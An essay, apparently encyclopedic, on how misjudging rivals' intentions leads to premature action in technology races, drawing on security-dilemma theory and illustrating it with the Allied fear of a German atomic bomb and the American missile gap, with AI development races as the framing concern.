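# Misperception of rivals' intentions and premature action in AI development races

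## Hostile intent, ambiguous signals and the choice to act or wait

In a development race, states or companies each try to build a powerful technology before the others do. Governments raced to build the atomic bomb and the long-range missile in the twentieth century. They now compete over artificial intelligence, as do frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Competitors usually hide their work, so each has to guess how far the others have got and what they intend to do with the result. Wrong guesses do the most harm when they lead to premature action, which means launching, deploying, arming or attacking out of fear of a rival before the evidence or the safety work justifies it.

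Most of the theory comes from political scientists who study war. Its central idea is the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe, so both arm. John Herz named it in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups living side by side with no authority above them have reason to fear attack. When they gather power to protect themselves, their neighbours feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives the first groups more to fear, even if nobody wants a war.

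### When the dilemma is sharp and when it is mild

The American political scientist Robert Jervis asked why, if Herz was right, states are not always in conflict. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) observes that a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. States seldom have such harmless defences. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but German leaders before 1914 knew that such a navy could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, whatever the British said about their purposes.

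The dilemma is worse when offence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Waiting is then dangerous, and even a state content with what it has may do best by attacking. The dilemma is also worse when offensive and defensive measures look alike, because a frightened state and a greedy one then buy the same weapons and an observer cannot tell them apart. Jervis described four possible worlds, depending on whether each of these conditions holds.

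| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive measures look alike | Peaceful states arm as aggressors do; arms races are likely, and a crisis rewards whoever strikes first | The dilemma remains, but moderate forces can keep both sides safe, and each can afford to react slowly |
| Offensive and defensive measures look different | Peaceful states can arm without menacing anyone, and attack weapons give warning, but aggression may still pay | Neither side has much to fear |

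Jervis thought most of history belongs in the top right-hand box. He placed Europe before the First World War closest to the top left, but granted that no case fits that box completely and that his theory does not easily explain how the same powers got through earlier crises without fighting.

Beliefs about weapons contributed more to the outbreak of war in 1914 than the weapons themselves did. Most decision-makers expected a short war that the attacker would win, and both sides thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. Each also knew that the other thought so. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the armies had known this beforehand, they would have rushed for their own trenches. The admirals, however, knew that submarines, mines and coastal forts made an assault on a fleet in harbour hopeless,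 so when war came each navy prepared to defend itself.

The choice to act or wait also depends on how badly a state would suffer if it wrongly trusted a rival. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, as an island, could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear and still stop him. Austria had strong powers on every side and would have been in grave danger by then, so it policed its neighbours' politics. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb centred on the same question. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

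These conditions also apply to technologies that capture no territory. A lead that would let its holder disable or dominate the others has the same effect as an offensive advantage, and research that is equally useful for protection and attack hides intent. American and Chinese officials face this problem with AI.

### Two models of how conflict starts

When a rival enlarges its forces, the spiral model and the deterrence model imply opposite responses. In the spiral model, conflict grows because each side mistakes the other's fear for aggression, so reassurance helps. In the deterrence model, conflict comes from a real aggressor who sees restraint as weakness, so firmness helps.

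The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"* explains that both models trace war to a false expectation. In a spiral, one side punishes the other, expecting better behaviour. The other becomes angry or frightened and behaves worse, and the punisher concludes that the punishment was too mild. In a failure of deterrence, one side makes concessions, expecting better behaviour, but the other infers that threats work and makes more of them. This leads to war when the conceding side finally stands firm and the other mistakenly disbelieves it and goes too far.

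The policy recommended under each model is therefore the one that causes the conflict under the other. Firmness starts a spiral if the rival is frightened, and conciliation invites further demands if the rival is an aggressor.

A rival's conduct does not easily reveal its intentions. Both an aggressor and an insecure state would want a large army. If the rival hardens after a show of firmness, spiral theorists conclude that the firmness frightened it, while deterrence theorists conclude that it is an aggressor who needs firmer handling. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argues that the two camps' Cold War dispute was over what the Soviet Union wanted, and that they differed little in morals, methods or general theory. He complained that the spiral theorists had supplied little or no evidence for their assumption that the Soviet Union was basically defensive.

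The handout offers some tests for choosing between the models. The first is whether the rival is an aggressor and knows that it is one, since an aggressor who knows it will assume that everyone else knows too and will read any concession as weakness. The others are whether the rival's demands are legitimate, at least in its own eyes, and whether getting what it wants would give it more power to take more. The last test is especially relevant to technology races, where a lead may help its holder to extend it. But all of the tests require knowledge of the rival's mind or prospects, which is what the two camps disagree about.

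Misperception is also not the only cause of competition between rivals. Charles Glaser argued in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that the security dilemma gives the spiral model a rational foundation, since two states that want only security can end up competing without any error in reasoning. A government can understand its rival perfectly and still have no safe way to stand down.

### Three things to misjudge

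A competitor can be wrong about a rival's capability, the rival's intent, or how the rival will interpret the competitor's own actions. These errors call for different remedies. Espionage, inspection or published results can correct a mistake about capability. Mistakes about intent are harder to correct, because a government may not know what it would do in circumstances that have not arisen, and its successors may want something else. Mistakes about how one's own conduct looks to a rival are perhaps the easiest to miss, because the people who make them are not looking at the rival.

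For example, Jervis cites George Quester's study of bombing in the first eighteen months of the Second World War, when Germany, and to a lesser extent Britain, wanted to limit which targets they bombed. Each side knew its own limits and its reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and assumed the enemy understood them too. Both sides also bombed less accurately than they believed, so the destruction did not match the restraint their planners intended.

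Jervis traced such mistakes to a few recurring sources. The most general is that people see what they expect. In an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, subjects took longer to recognise playing cards with reversed colours, such as a red spade, than ordinary cards, and at first often mistook the reversed cards for normal ones. For at least ten years after 1871, most European statesmen still suspected Bismarck of planning wars, though his main goal had become to protect what Germany held. His manoeuvres to keep the peace looked much like his earlier ones to prepare for war.

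Evidence about intentions is nearly always ambiguous, and nobody can interpret it without some theory, so it is not stupid to read it in light of existing beliefs. Jervis points out that Churchill, who was right about Hitler, fitted each piece of news into his existing view just as Chamberlain did.

Rivals also look more unified and deliberate than they are. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa acted provocatively on their own initiative, and each government assumed the other's agents were carrying out official policy. This error leads observers to mistake an accident, a rogue subordinate's actions or a quarrel between departments for a plan.

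Finally, people think it is obvious that they mean no harm. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that any nation that felt threatened by the new NATO treaty should remember the proverb "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". Someone who reasons this way rules out having frightened an innocent party, and takes a rival's objections as proof of guilt.

Jervis hypothesized that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. He relied on his impression that false alarms have been more common in history than cases of an aggressor lulling statesmen into a false sense of security, and he did not count either. The laboratory findings are also limited because they concern individuals, and Jervis warned against applying them to whole governments without great care.

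### How much a build-up should change one's mind

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the effect of these errors easy to see. Take invented numbers. Before any news arrives, an analyst puts the chance that the rival is hostile at 20%. A hostile rival would build up its forces 90% of the time. A defensive one, being frightened, would do so 60% of the time. The analyst now sees a build-up. The chance that the rival is hostile becomes

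(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%.

The build-up barely changes the analyst's estimate that the rival is hostile, because it is nearly as likely under the innocent explanation. A colleague also starts at 20% but thinks a defensive rival would build up only 10% of the time, because it has nothing to fear from us. The colleague's estimate rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. Accepting Acheson's proverb therefore raises the estimate by 42 percentage points. After a second, independent build-up, the analyst's estimate rises to 36% and the colleague's to 95%.

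A third person might accept the analyst's view of how defensive states behave but start with a 60% belief that this rival is hostile. After a single build-up, that person also reaches 69%. The final figure doesn't show which belief produced it, and the two people need different information. Better knowledge of the rival's aims would help the person who began at 60%, while the colleague needs to learn how frightening his own side looks.

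Evidence changes a careful observer's estimate of a rival's intent only if hostile and defensive rivals would behave differently, which is why costly signals matter. A costly signal is an act that shows intent because an actor with the opposite intent would be unwilling to accept the loss it involves. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is hostile. Suppose also that a defensive rival would give up some offensive weapon 30% of the time, and a hostile one 3% of the time. If the observer sees the rival give up the weapon, the estimated chance that it is hostile falls to about 2%. A speech about peace leaves the estimate at 20%, because either kind of rival would happily make one.

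The naval agreements of the 1920s come close to a real case of rivals signaling peaceful intent. Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, except Hawaii. Each gave up means of attacking the other, which a government planning early conquest would have been unlikely to do. But a signal shows intent only at the time it is sent. By 1941 Japan's leaders were seeking to take Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, and Japan's restraint in 1922 was no guide to their intentions. Jervis suggests two partial substitutes for trust that are less vulnerable to such changes. Inspection gives warning when a state changes course, and splitting one large bargain into many small ones limits the damage from a single betrayal.

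### Acting too soon and waiting too long

Leaders who move first do so for one of two reasons. They act preemptively when they believe a rival's move is imminent. The armies of 1914 were tempted to do this because each feared that the other would mobilise first. Leaders act preventively when they expect the rival to be stronger later. They can have this motive even without a crisis, because a peaceful government cannot commit its successors to peace.

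The distinction between an imminent attack and a long-term threat affects how soon evidence can test a prediction. A report that the rival will strike on Tuesday can be checked by Wednesday, but a forecast that the rival will be dominant in ten years may be wrong for nine years without anyone being able to show it. Bismarck compared preventive war to suicide from fear of death, yet he also said that no government that thinks war is inevitable would let the enemy choose when it starts.

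A government or company that acts on a false alarm causes needless conflict, wastes money or skips safety work, and may turn a defensive rival into a hostile one. If it waits too long, it faces an enemy that is better prepared. How sure it must be before acting depends on how harmful each error is relative to the other. If they are equally harmful, it should act when the chance of hostility is above 50%, so the analyst at 27% should wait and the colleague at 69% should act. If being caught unprepared is three times as harmful as a needless clash, the threshold falls to 25% and both should act. Jervis made the same point without numbers, arguing that leaders who know they tend to overrate hostility may still be right to guard against it.

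This calculation treats the rival's character as fixed, whereas the security dilemma is a theory of how one's own precautions change it. Cautious actors tend to overlook this drawback of "playing safe". Formal models of technology races are attempts to represent the feedback mathematically, with each competitor's risk-taking depending on what it believes about the other.

The danger of waiting too long is just as real. British governments in the 1930s had concluded that misunderstanding caused the First World War, and they treated Hitler as if he had limited grievances that fair treatment would satisfy. Jervis, who sympathizes with the spiral theorists on many points, says that this policy helped destroy Europe.

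In October 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike deep inside Israel. Because of this belief, Israeli analysts dismissed the warning signs they received and took the Egyptian troops gathering along the Suez Canal for an exercise. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

### What argument inside a government can do

Somebody inside a government or company usually holds the right view, but whether it prevails depends partly on how the argument is conducted. Jervis recommended that leaders keep devil's advocates to look for evidence in favour of unpopular hypotheses. He suggested that the attack on Pearl Harbor might have been less of a surprise if someone in Washington in 1941 had been assigned to prove that Japan would strike there. He thought people who believed the unpopular view and had a stake in it would do the job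 better than people playing a part. He also acknowledged that the practice would divert effort and cause internal quarrels.

An organisation whose budget or standing depends on a particular view of the enemy will tend to find that view confirmed. Jervis thought this was true of the CIA, although its director, Allen Dulles, had claimed that its exclusion from policy-making kept it largely free of bias. Policy debate can also entrench a reading of a rival's intentions, because people tend to hold beliefs that all favour the same policy. In Finland in the winter of 1939, those who thought that giving Russia a military base would be disastrous also thought that Russia would back down if refused, while those who thought that Russia would fight also thought the concession bearable. The two questions are logically independent, so a faction that finds that every consideration supports its position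 should be suspicious of its own reasoning.

When contrary evidence arrives gradually, people can explain away each small piece, whereas the same evidence arriving all at once can force them to change their minds. People who have spent weeks drawing up a plan also tend to think its meaning will be clear to a rival who took no part in the planning.

The race for the atomic bomb, the missile and war scares of the Cold War and the present contests over AI differ in almost every detail, but five questions allow a comparison between them:

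1. What did the decision-makers see?
2. How did they read it, and what did that reading assume about the rival's capability, its intent and its view of them?
3. Who inside urged action, and who urged waiting?
4. What did they do?
5. What did they or historians later learn about the rival?

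## The race against a German atomic bomb, 1939–1945

The fear of a German atomic bomb began with a discovery by Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin. In January 1939 physicists learned that the two had split the uranium nucleus by firing neutrons at it. Each split releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction, and a fast enough chain reaction can power a bomb.

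According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the United States government's own history, American-born physicists had so little experience of military work that they hardly realised what they needed to do. A small group of foreign-born physicists around Leo Szilard, a Hungarian, did most of the early lobbying. In the spring of 1939 they tried to keep fission research out of the journals.

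### What Szilard and Einstein knew

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that he and Szilard had prepared. Einstein (1939) gave two pieces of evidence about Germany: it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist whose father was a senior official in the German foreign ministry, worked at the Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium experiments.

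Both facts had innocent explanations. A government that wanted uranium for power stations, or suspected that the ore would become valuable, would also have stopped exports, and a leading physics institute would have repeated the experiments under any regime. The refugees were alarmed mostly because of what they already believed about Hitler.

Szilard and Einstein were partly right. In September 1939 the German army set nuclear physicists to work on fission under the army physicist Kurt Diebner. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* recounts that the recruits included Werner Heisenberg, the country's leading theorist, and that the project was gathering speed by the time Roosevelt received their letter in October. Szilard and Einstein could not know whether Germany would go on to build the factories that a bomb requires.

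The letter brought in little money at first, and Szilard complained of inadequate funds until the end of 1941. Roosevelt approved a full atomic programme only in October 1941, and the Americans began moving from research to production in the summer of 1942, when fear of Germany was at its height. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory in Chicago, warned that the Germans might drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about the German project and assumed that the Germans knew whatever the Americans knew and had started sooner. The warning also helped his case for a faster programme, so he had a reason not to question it.

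Vannevar Bush, the engineer who oversaw American wartime science, was more candid about how little he knew. In his December 1942 *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, he told the vice president, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff that Germany might be six months or a year ahead. He knew that German work had begun in 1939 and that Germany was taking heavy water, which helps sustain a chain reaction by slowing neutrons without absorbing many of them, from a plant in conquered Norway. Beyond that, he admitted, comparisons were "nearly pure speculation". He still recommended giving the project the highest priority.

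### Germany decides against a bomb

By then the German army had given up on building an atomic bomb. *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (Walker, 2024) describes a review in the winter of 1941–42 that made it clear Germany could not build atomic bombs in time to affect the war. Army Ordnance handed the work to the Reich Research Council, which managed civilian science.

German physicists knew that a bomb was possible in principle. On 26 February 1942 Heisenberg, in *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*, told senior officials that pure uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would be "an explosive material of unimaginable force", but very hard to obtain. He added that a working reactor would produce element 94, now called plutonium, which would be just as powerful and much easier to separate. Germany did not yet have a working reactor. Heisenberg also did not say how much material a bomb would need, which officials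 would have had to know to decide whether to build one.

On 4 June 1942 Heisenberg spoke to military commanders and Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, gives three reasons for the decision that followed, which was not to pursue a bomb. Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, which was too long. Other weapons needed the raw materials and labour. And Heisenberg could not guarantee that a fission explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. Belfield credits the decision to Hitler, but historians describe the army's withdrawal from the uranium project and Speer's conclusion that a bomb was futile. Speer then backed the V-2 rocket. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the rocket's cost at about two billion marks and the uranium project's wartime budget at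 about ten million.

Heisenberg later gave a more flattering explanation. In an interview published by Stadt Haigerloch, the town where the last German reactor experiment took place, he said that the scientists had avoided asking for much money in 1942 because an order to build bomb factories was the last thing they wanted. He had an interest in this account and gave it long after the event. In the same answer, he said they knew they could not build a bomb within two or three years, which would have been reason enough not to ask for much. Wellerstein (2015), in *What did Bohr do at Los Alamos?*, finds no evidence that Heisenberg sabotaged the project.

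Historians still argue over whether the Germans tried and failed to build a bomb. Walker thinks the answer depends on what "try" means, because the state never made the industrial effort but the scientists worked as hard as their materials allowed. Popp and colleagues dispute the claim about the scientists. They argue that nobody in Germany worked out how a bomb would function, which Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had done in Britain in the spring of 1940, and that no one in authority asked the scientists to. They estimate that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means, and that a few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944 only if an aggressive programme had begun by about the middle of 1940. If they are right, Germany lost its chance two years before Compton's warning.

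### The drawing Bohr brought

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and reached the United States that December. He brought a drawing that he associated with Heisenberg, who had visited him in Copenhagen in September 1941 and raised the military uses of atomic energy. Bohr's son Aage recalled in *The War Years and the Prospects Raised by the Atomic Weapons* (1967) that the visit strengthened their impression that Germany attached great military importance to the subject. Physics Today reports that Bohr, in letters he drafted after the war but never sent, reminded Heisenberg of his arrangements with the German authorities.

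Bohr showed the drawing to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Both men feared it might be a German weapon design. Groves had Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, call a meeting there on 31 December 1943. The physicists Hans Bethe and Edward Teller worked through the design and concluded that it was a reactor, which could never explode like a bomb.

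The origin of the drawing is disputed. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books in 2001, the writer Thomas Powers relied on Bethe, who remembered Bohr telling him that Heisenberg had drawn it. Aage Bohr had denied that Heisenberg drew any such sketch in 1941. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein conjectured that another German, Hans Jensen, had drawn or described the reactor for Bohr on a later visit. That would explain why Bohr told the British early in 1943 that atomic energy had no practicable immediate use, but wrote to them a few months later about uranium in a tank of heavy water. Powers replied that nobody, including Jensen, had claimed that he did this. The original drawing has disappeared, so the question may stay open.

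Whoever made the drawing, the Los Alamos analysis of it was less conclusive than it seems. Reactors make plutonium, and Bush had written a year earlier that the Germans seemed to be following that path to a bomb. An engineer designing a power station could have drawn the same reactor as one working towards a plutonium bomb. The impression that Bohr brought with the drawing was also two years old. The German army was still running the uranium project in September 1941, but it had left the project nearly two years before the Los Alamos meeting.

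### What Alsos found, and who left

British intelligence concluded at about the same time that the German programme was making no real progress, because it saw no sign of factories and could trace Heisenberg's movements too easily for someone working on a secret bomb. Groves agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but he wrote to the British in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while reports of German uranium stocks and of the scientists' early interest remained unexplained. Failure to find a secret project is weak evidence that there isn't one, and Groves expected those who said the danger had passed to prove it.

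Groves had set up a unit called Alsos to follow the Allied armies into Europe and seize laboratories, documents and scientists. In November 1944 its scientific head, the Dutch-born physicist Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one within a reasonable time. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the Allies captured the German materials and scientists in the spring of 1945. Politicians had begun to relax earlier. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, and by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

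Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined to deter Hitler. For some time he had doubted that the Germans could be ahead, since the work was taking the Americans so long, but he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut, he says in a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. When he learned late in 1944 that they had given up, he asked to leave, the only scientist to do so for that reason. His superior, James Chadwick, saw a thick security file that amounted to an accusation of spying, according to *Rotblat* (2009), a blog post that quotes Rotblat's own account. Belfield cites Daniel Ellsberg, the former nuclear planner, who says that a threat of deportation kept Rotblat from telling his colleagues why he was leaving.

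The others had reasons to stay that did not depend on Germany. As early as December 1942 Bush had argued that the work might be worth pursuing even if the war ended first, because reactors could supply power and might produce an explosive as a by-product, and the United States had to be among the nations that possessed them. In April 1945, two weeks before Germany surrendered, Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the bomb was meant to win the war sooner and keep the American lead afterwards. After the surrender the United States was still at war with Japan, which Bush had never considered a serious competitor. In July Szilard and about 70 other scientists signed a petition reminding the government that they had built the bomb as a defence against Germany, and asking that it not be used unless Japan had first refused to surrender.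 James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept the petition from reaching President Truman.

### The Germans' own mistake

In the last weeks of the war a German team was still trying to build a reactor that would sustain a chain reaction, unaware that the Americans had done so in December 1942. From July 1945 the British interned ten of the German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Walker's history recounts that the prisoners were incredulous when they heard about Hiroshima, and that Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium. They reacted as people would if they believed they led the field.

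The Germans had some warning of the American work. In his February 1942 lecture, Heisenberg said that American researchers seemed to be working on uranium-235 "with considerable emphasis". By 1944 there was much more evidence. Contractors interviewed about 400,000 people for construction jobs at a single uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and more than 262,000 for the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State. Popp and colleagues say that German intelligence apparently did not suspect any of this or want to find out.

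Each side had judged the other by its own example. Compton assumed that the Germans would do what the Americans were doing. The Germans decided that a bomb was too hard for them to build in wartime and assumed that it was too hard for everyone else too.

### Was it a mistaken sprint?

In "Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'" (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue that American scientists raced to build the bomb against a Germany that was not racing, and they pair the case with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The American effort hastened the arrival of nuclear weapons, took 0.4% of the country's output in 1944 and gave Soviet spies nuclear secrets to steal, but it did not deter Hitler from building or using a bomb. In an earlier essay, Belfield had suggested that it brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade. Both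 essays are warnings about AI, and they appeared before the recent calls for a Manhattan Project to build it.

Belfield and Ruhl also concede that the scientists were "surely right" to push for the sprint in 1942, given what they knew. So whether the sprint was a mistake depends on when the Americans could have known better and how much they had committed by then.

| Date | What a perfect spy would have reported | What the Americans had committed |
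|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1939 | The army has started a research project | Almost nothing |
| Summer 1942 | The army has withdrawn, and Speer thinks a bomb would come too late | The Manhattan Project, formally established in August, with $85 million available by December |
| End of 1943 | Small-scale reactor research and no factories | Huge plants under construction at Oak Ridge and Hanford |
| November 1944 | The same | A workforce that had peaked at about 125,000 |

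An accurate report in 1939 would have strengthened the case for an American programme. The best chance to slow down came between June 1942 and February 1943, when work began on the largest plants. But a report of Speer's meeting would have described a decision he could reverse. The Americans could not tell whether a reversal would matter, because they did not know how long a bomb takes to build. Bush expected the programme to cost $400 million, and it cost about $2 billion. The Americans learned how hard the job was by doing it, and Rotblat's doubts about the German programme came partly from seeing how long the American one took.

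If a Nazi monopoly would have been fifty times as harmful as an unnecessary American bomb, continuing was justified as long as the chance of a German bomb was above 1 in 51, or about 2%. In 1942 nobody could have put the chance that low, but by the end of 1943 an official who trusted British intelligence might have. Groves wanted certainty instead of applying a threshold, and hardly any intelligence could have removed every doubt before Germany was captured.

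A reader of Belfield's essay objected that it suffers from hindsight, since the worst fears about Hitler could have been true. Belfield agreed that the actions of 1939–42 were defensible, but replied that accurate information in 1942 or 1943 would still have been useful. Another reader pointed out that he had chosen two cases that fit his thesis. Belfield answered that he meant the essay as a cautionary tale and had not claimed a general pattern. He had also noted an error in the other direction, the American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build a bomb. The Soviets tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

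Belfield's view that the sprint advanced the bomb by a decade is also a guess. Bush's interest in atomic power suggests that some American programme would have continued despite reassuring intelligence about Germany's bomb programme, though probably more slowly. Bush warned that without the highest priority, delays might make it inadvisable to continue the work for wartime use, and Congress would have had less reason to fund a crash effort in peacetime.

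The argument that the project was a mistaken sprint is much stronger for its last eighteen months than for its start. By 1944 the Americans had good evidence that they had no rival in the race, but only Rotblat resigned because of it. Belfield says that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one.

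## The missile gap and the Cuban missile crisis, 1957–1962

In the late 1950s American officials again feared that a totalitarian state was beating them to a decisive weapon, this time the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). An ICBM could carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States in about half an hour. Belfield and Ruhl count the American response as their second mistaken sprint. Unlike Germany in 1942, the Soviet Union had a serious programme, and the Americans could monitor its tests, but they overestimated how many missiles it would deploy.

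### Sputnik, Soviet boasting and the Gaither report

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and on 4 October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Soviet engineers could clearly build a powerful missile, but American intelligence had almost no evidence about how many their government would order.

The estimators already had a number, however, which the journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, traces to an earlier scare about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison long-range bombers, and Air Force Intelligence reasoned that the Soviets must have about twice as many. The official forecast in 1956 was that the Soviets could have 500 within four or five years, roughly the number American analysts thought they would need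 to attack the United States. Then a CIA group under the economist Edward Proctor noticed that the Bisons' tail numbers ended only in 0 to 4. The factory was making planes in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed ten.

The Soviets launched Sputnik as the bomber forecast was proving wrong. According to Kaplan, Air Force Intelligence essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500. In November 1957 the agencies jointly forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. In December they moved the date up to between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to a 1968 talking paper by the estimator Howard Stoertz, preserved in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

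The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears. In February 1959 he declared that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". The claim was false, but *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), reports that a CIA paper accepted it as fact that June.

A panel of outside experts added to the alarm. President Eisenhower's staff had asked it to study how to defend the country against nuclear attack, but its chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, told Eisenhower on 4 November 1957 that it had concentrated on the deterrent instead (State Department, *Memorandum of a Conference With the President*, 1957). For deterrence, the United States relied on the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which missiles could destroy on their airfields. The Gaither report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957),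 warned that SAC might be "almost completely vulnerable" by 1959 and that the risk would be unacceptable if the country failed to act at once.

This was the kind of offensive advantage that Jervis thought most dangerous. But the panel relied on official estimates of the threat's size, and Kaplan says its members had no way of knowing how little evidence supported them.

### Rival forecasts and the interests behind them

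By 1960 the agencies no longer agreed on how many launchers the Soviets would have. The joint estimate of August 1960, printed in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, gave three forecasts, each backed by different agencies. The figures for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the actual numbers come from Parkinson and Potter.

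| | Launchers, mid-1961 | Launchers, mid-1963 | What the agency stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 | A case for more American bombers and missiles |
| CIA | 150 | 400 | A larger role in military intelligence, if its analysis held up |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 | A larger share of the budget for other forces |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 | |

Every forecast was too high. The Army and Navy came closest, but few people in the CIA or the Air Force took their figures seriously, partly because their motive was so obvious. The Navy had also lost credibility because its intelligence chief, who had worked at the Oak Ridge atomic plant, refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb, Kaplan says. His low opinion of Soviet engineers also suited a low missile forecast. A critic who dismissed each forecast because of its author's interests would have rejected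 the most accurate one along with the least accurate.

The CIA had reasons both to lower its estimates and to keep them high. Proctor's analysts had built their reputation by contradicting the Air Force, but the agency's director, Allen Dulles, had endorsed the high estimates for years and had no alternative to offer. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was hiding Soviet tests. Dulles replied that there had been only six. Lanphier objected that Convair needed at least twenty tests before it could call a missile ready, so a country with six could not be about to deploy hundreds. He concluded that the CIA had miscounted the tests, while the CIA gradually concluded that its forecast was wrong.

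By August 1959 a group of missile experts advising Dulles expected to see 30 to 40 Soviet tests. There had been 25, and the experts decided that the Soviets were proceeding at a deliberate pace, with no crash programme. The analysts also asked American contractors what a force of 500 missiles would require, and estimated that it might take up to 500,000 construction workers, but they found no sign of such an effort. In 1960 an interagency group examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range.

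Stoertz writes that the estimators decided a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean none had occurred. In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, the Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the available evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

His argument was good, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that photographs had covered a fifth of the territory where missile bases were likely, and that the bases were scattered at random. With eight launchers at each base, which later proved typical, a force of 140 launchers would have needed 18 bases. The chance that the photographs missed all 18 would be 0.8^18, or about 2%, while the chance that they missed a single base would be 80%. An analyst who at first thought one base and 18 equally likely should then have been about 98% sure that there was only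 one. But the same photographs would have been little help in distinguishing one base from two.

The calculation also assumes that a base would be visible in photographs. SAC intelligence officers claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries, and anyone who believed this would not have taken a photograph showing no missiles as evidence that there were none.

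Secrecy kept the agencies' disagreement from people who could have used it. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending the joint estimates to contractors such as the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's research institute, whose analysts then saw mainly the Air Force figures. They knew the numbers might be wrong, so they tested their conclusions against Soviet attacks with as few as 150 missiles and considered this cautious. Kaplan says they did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

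### Why Eisenhower held back

Eisenhower responded to the Gaither report by ordering further studies. His administration started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes after Sputnik. But he resisted demands for much more, for two reasons that his critics in Congress did not know about.

The U-2, a secret spy plane, had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 and found no missile bases outside the test ranges. The photographs gave reason to doubt that the Soviets had a large missile force, but they could not rule one out. Stoertz explained in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986), from the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, that measuring the programme meant looking at a great deal of territory, which the U-2 could not cover. Eisenhower had also stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly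 because the Soviets protested and partly because he hoped for an arms agreement.

Eisenhower's second reason for doubting the missile gap was the earlier bomber gap. In 1958 he asked his staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of it. Goodpaster found that the old estimates depended on assumed production rates and on a second Bison factory that the Soviets never built. Eisenhower could then see that the same people were using the same methods to predict a new gap. This gave him a sound reason to discount the forecast without new intelligence about the Soviet Union.

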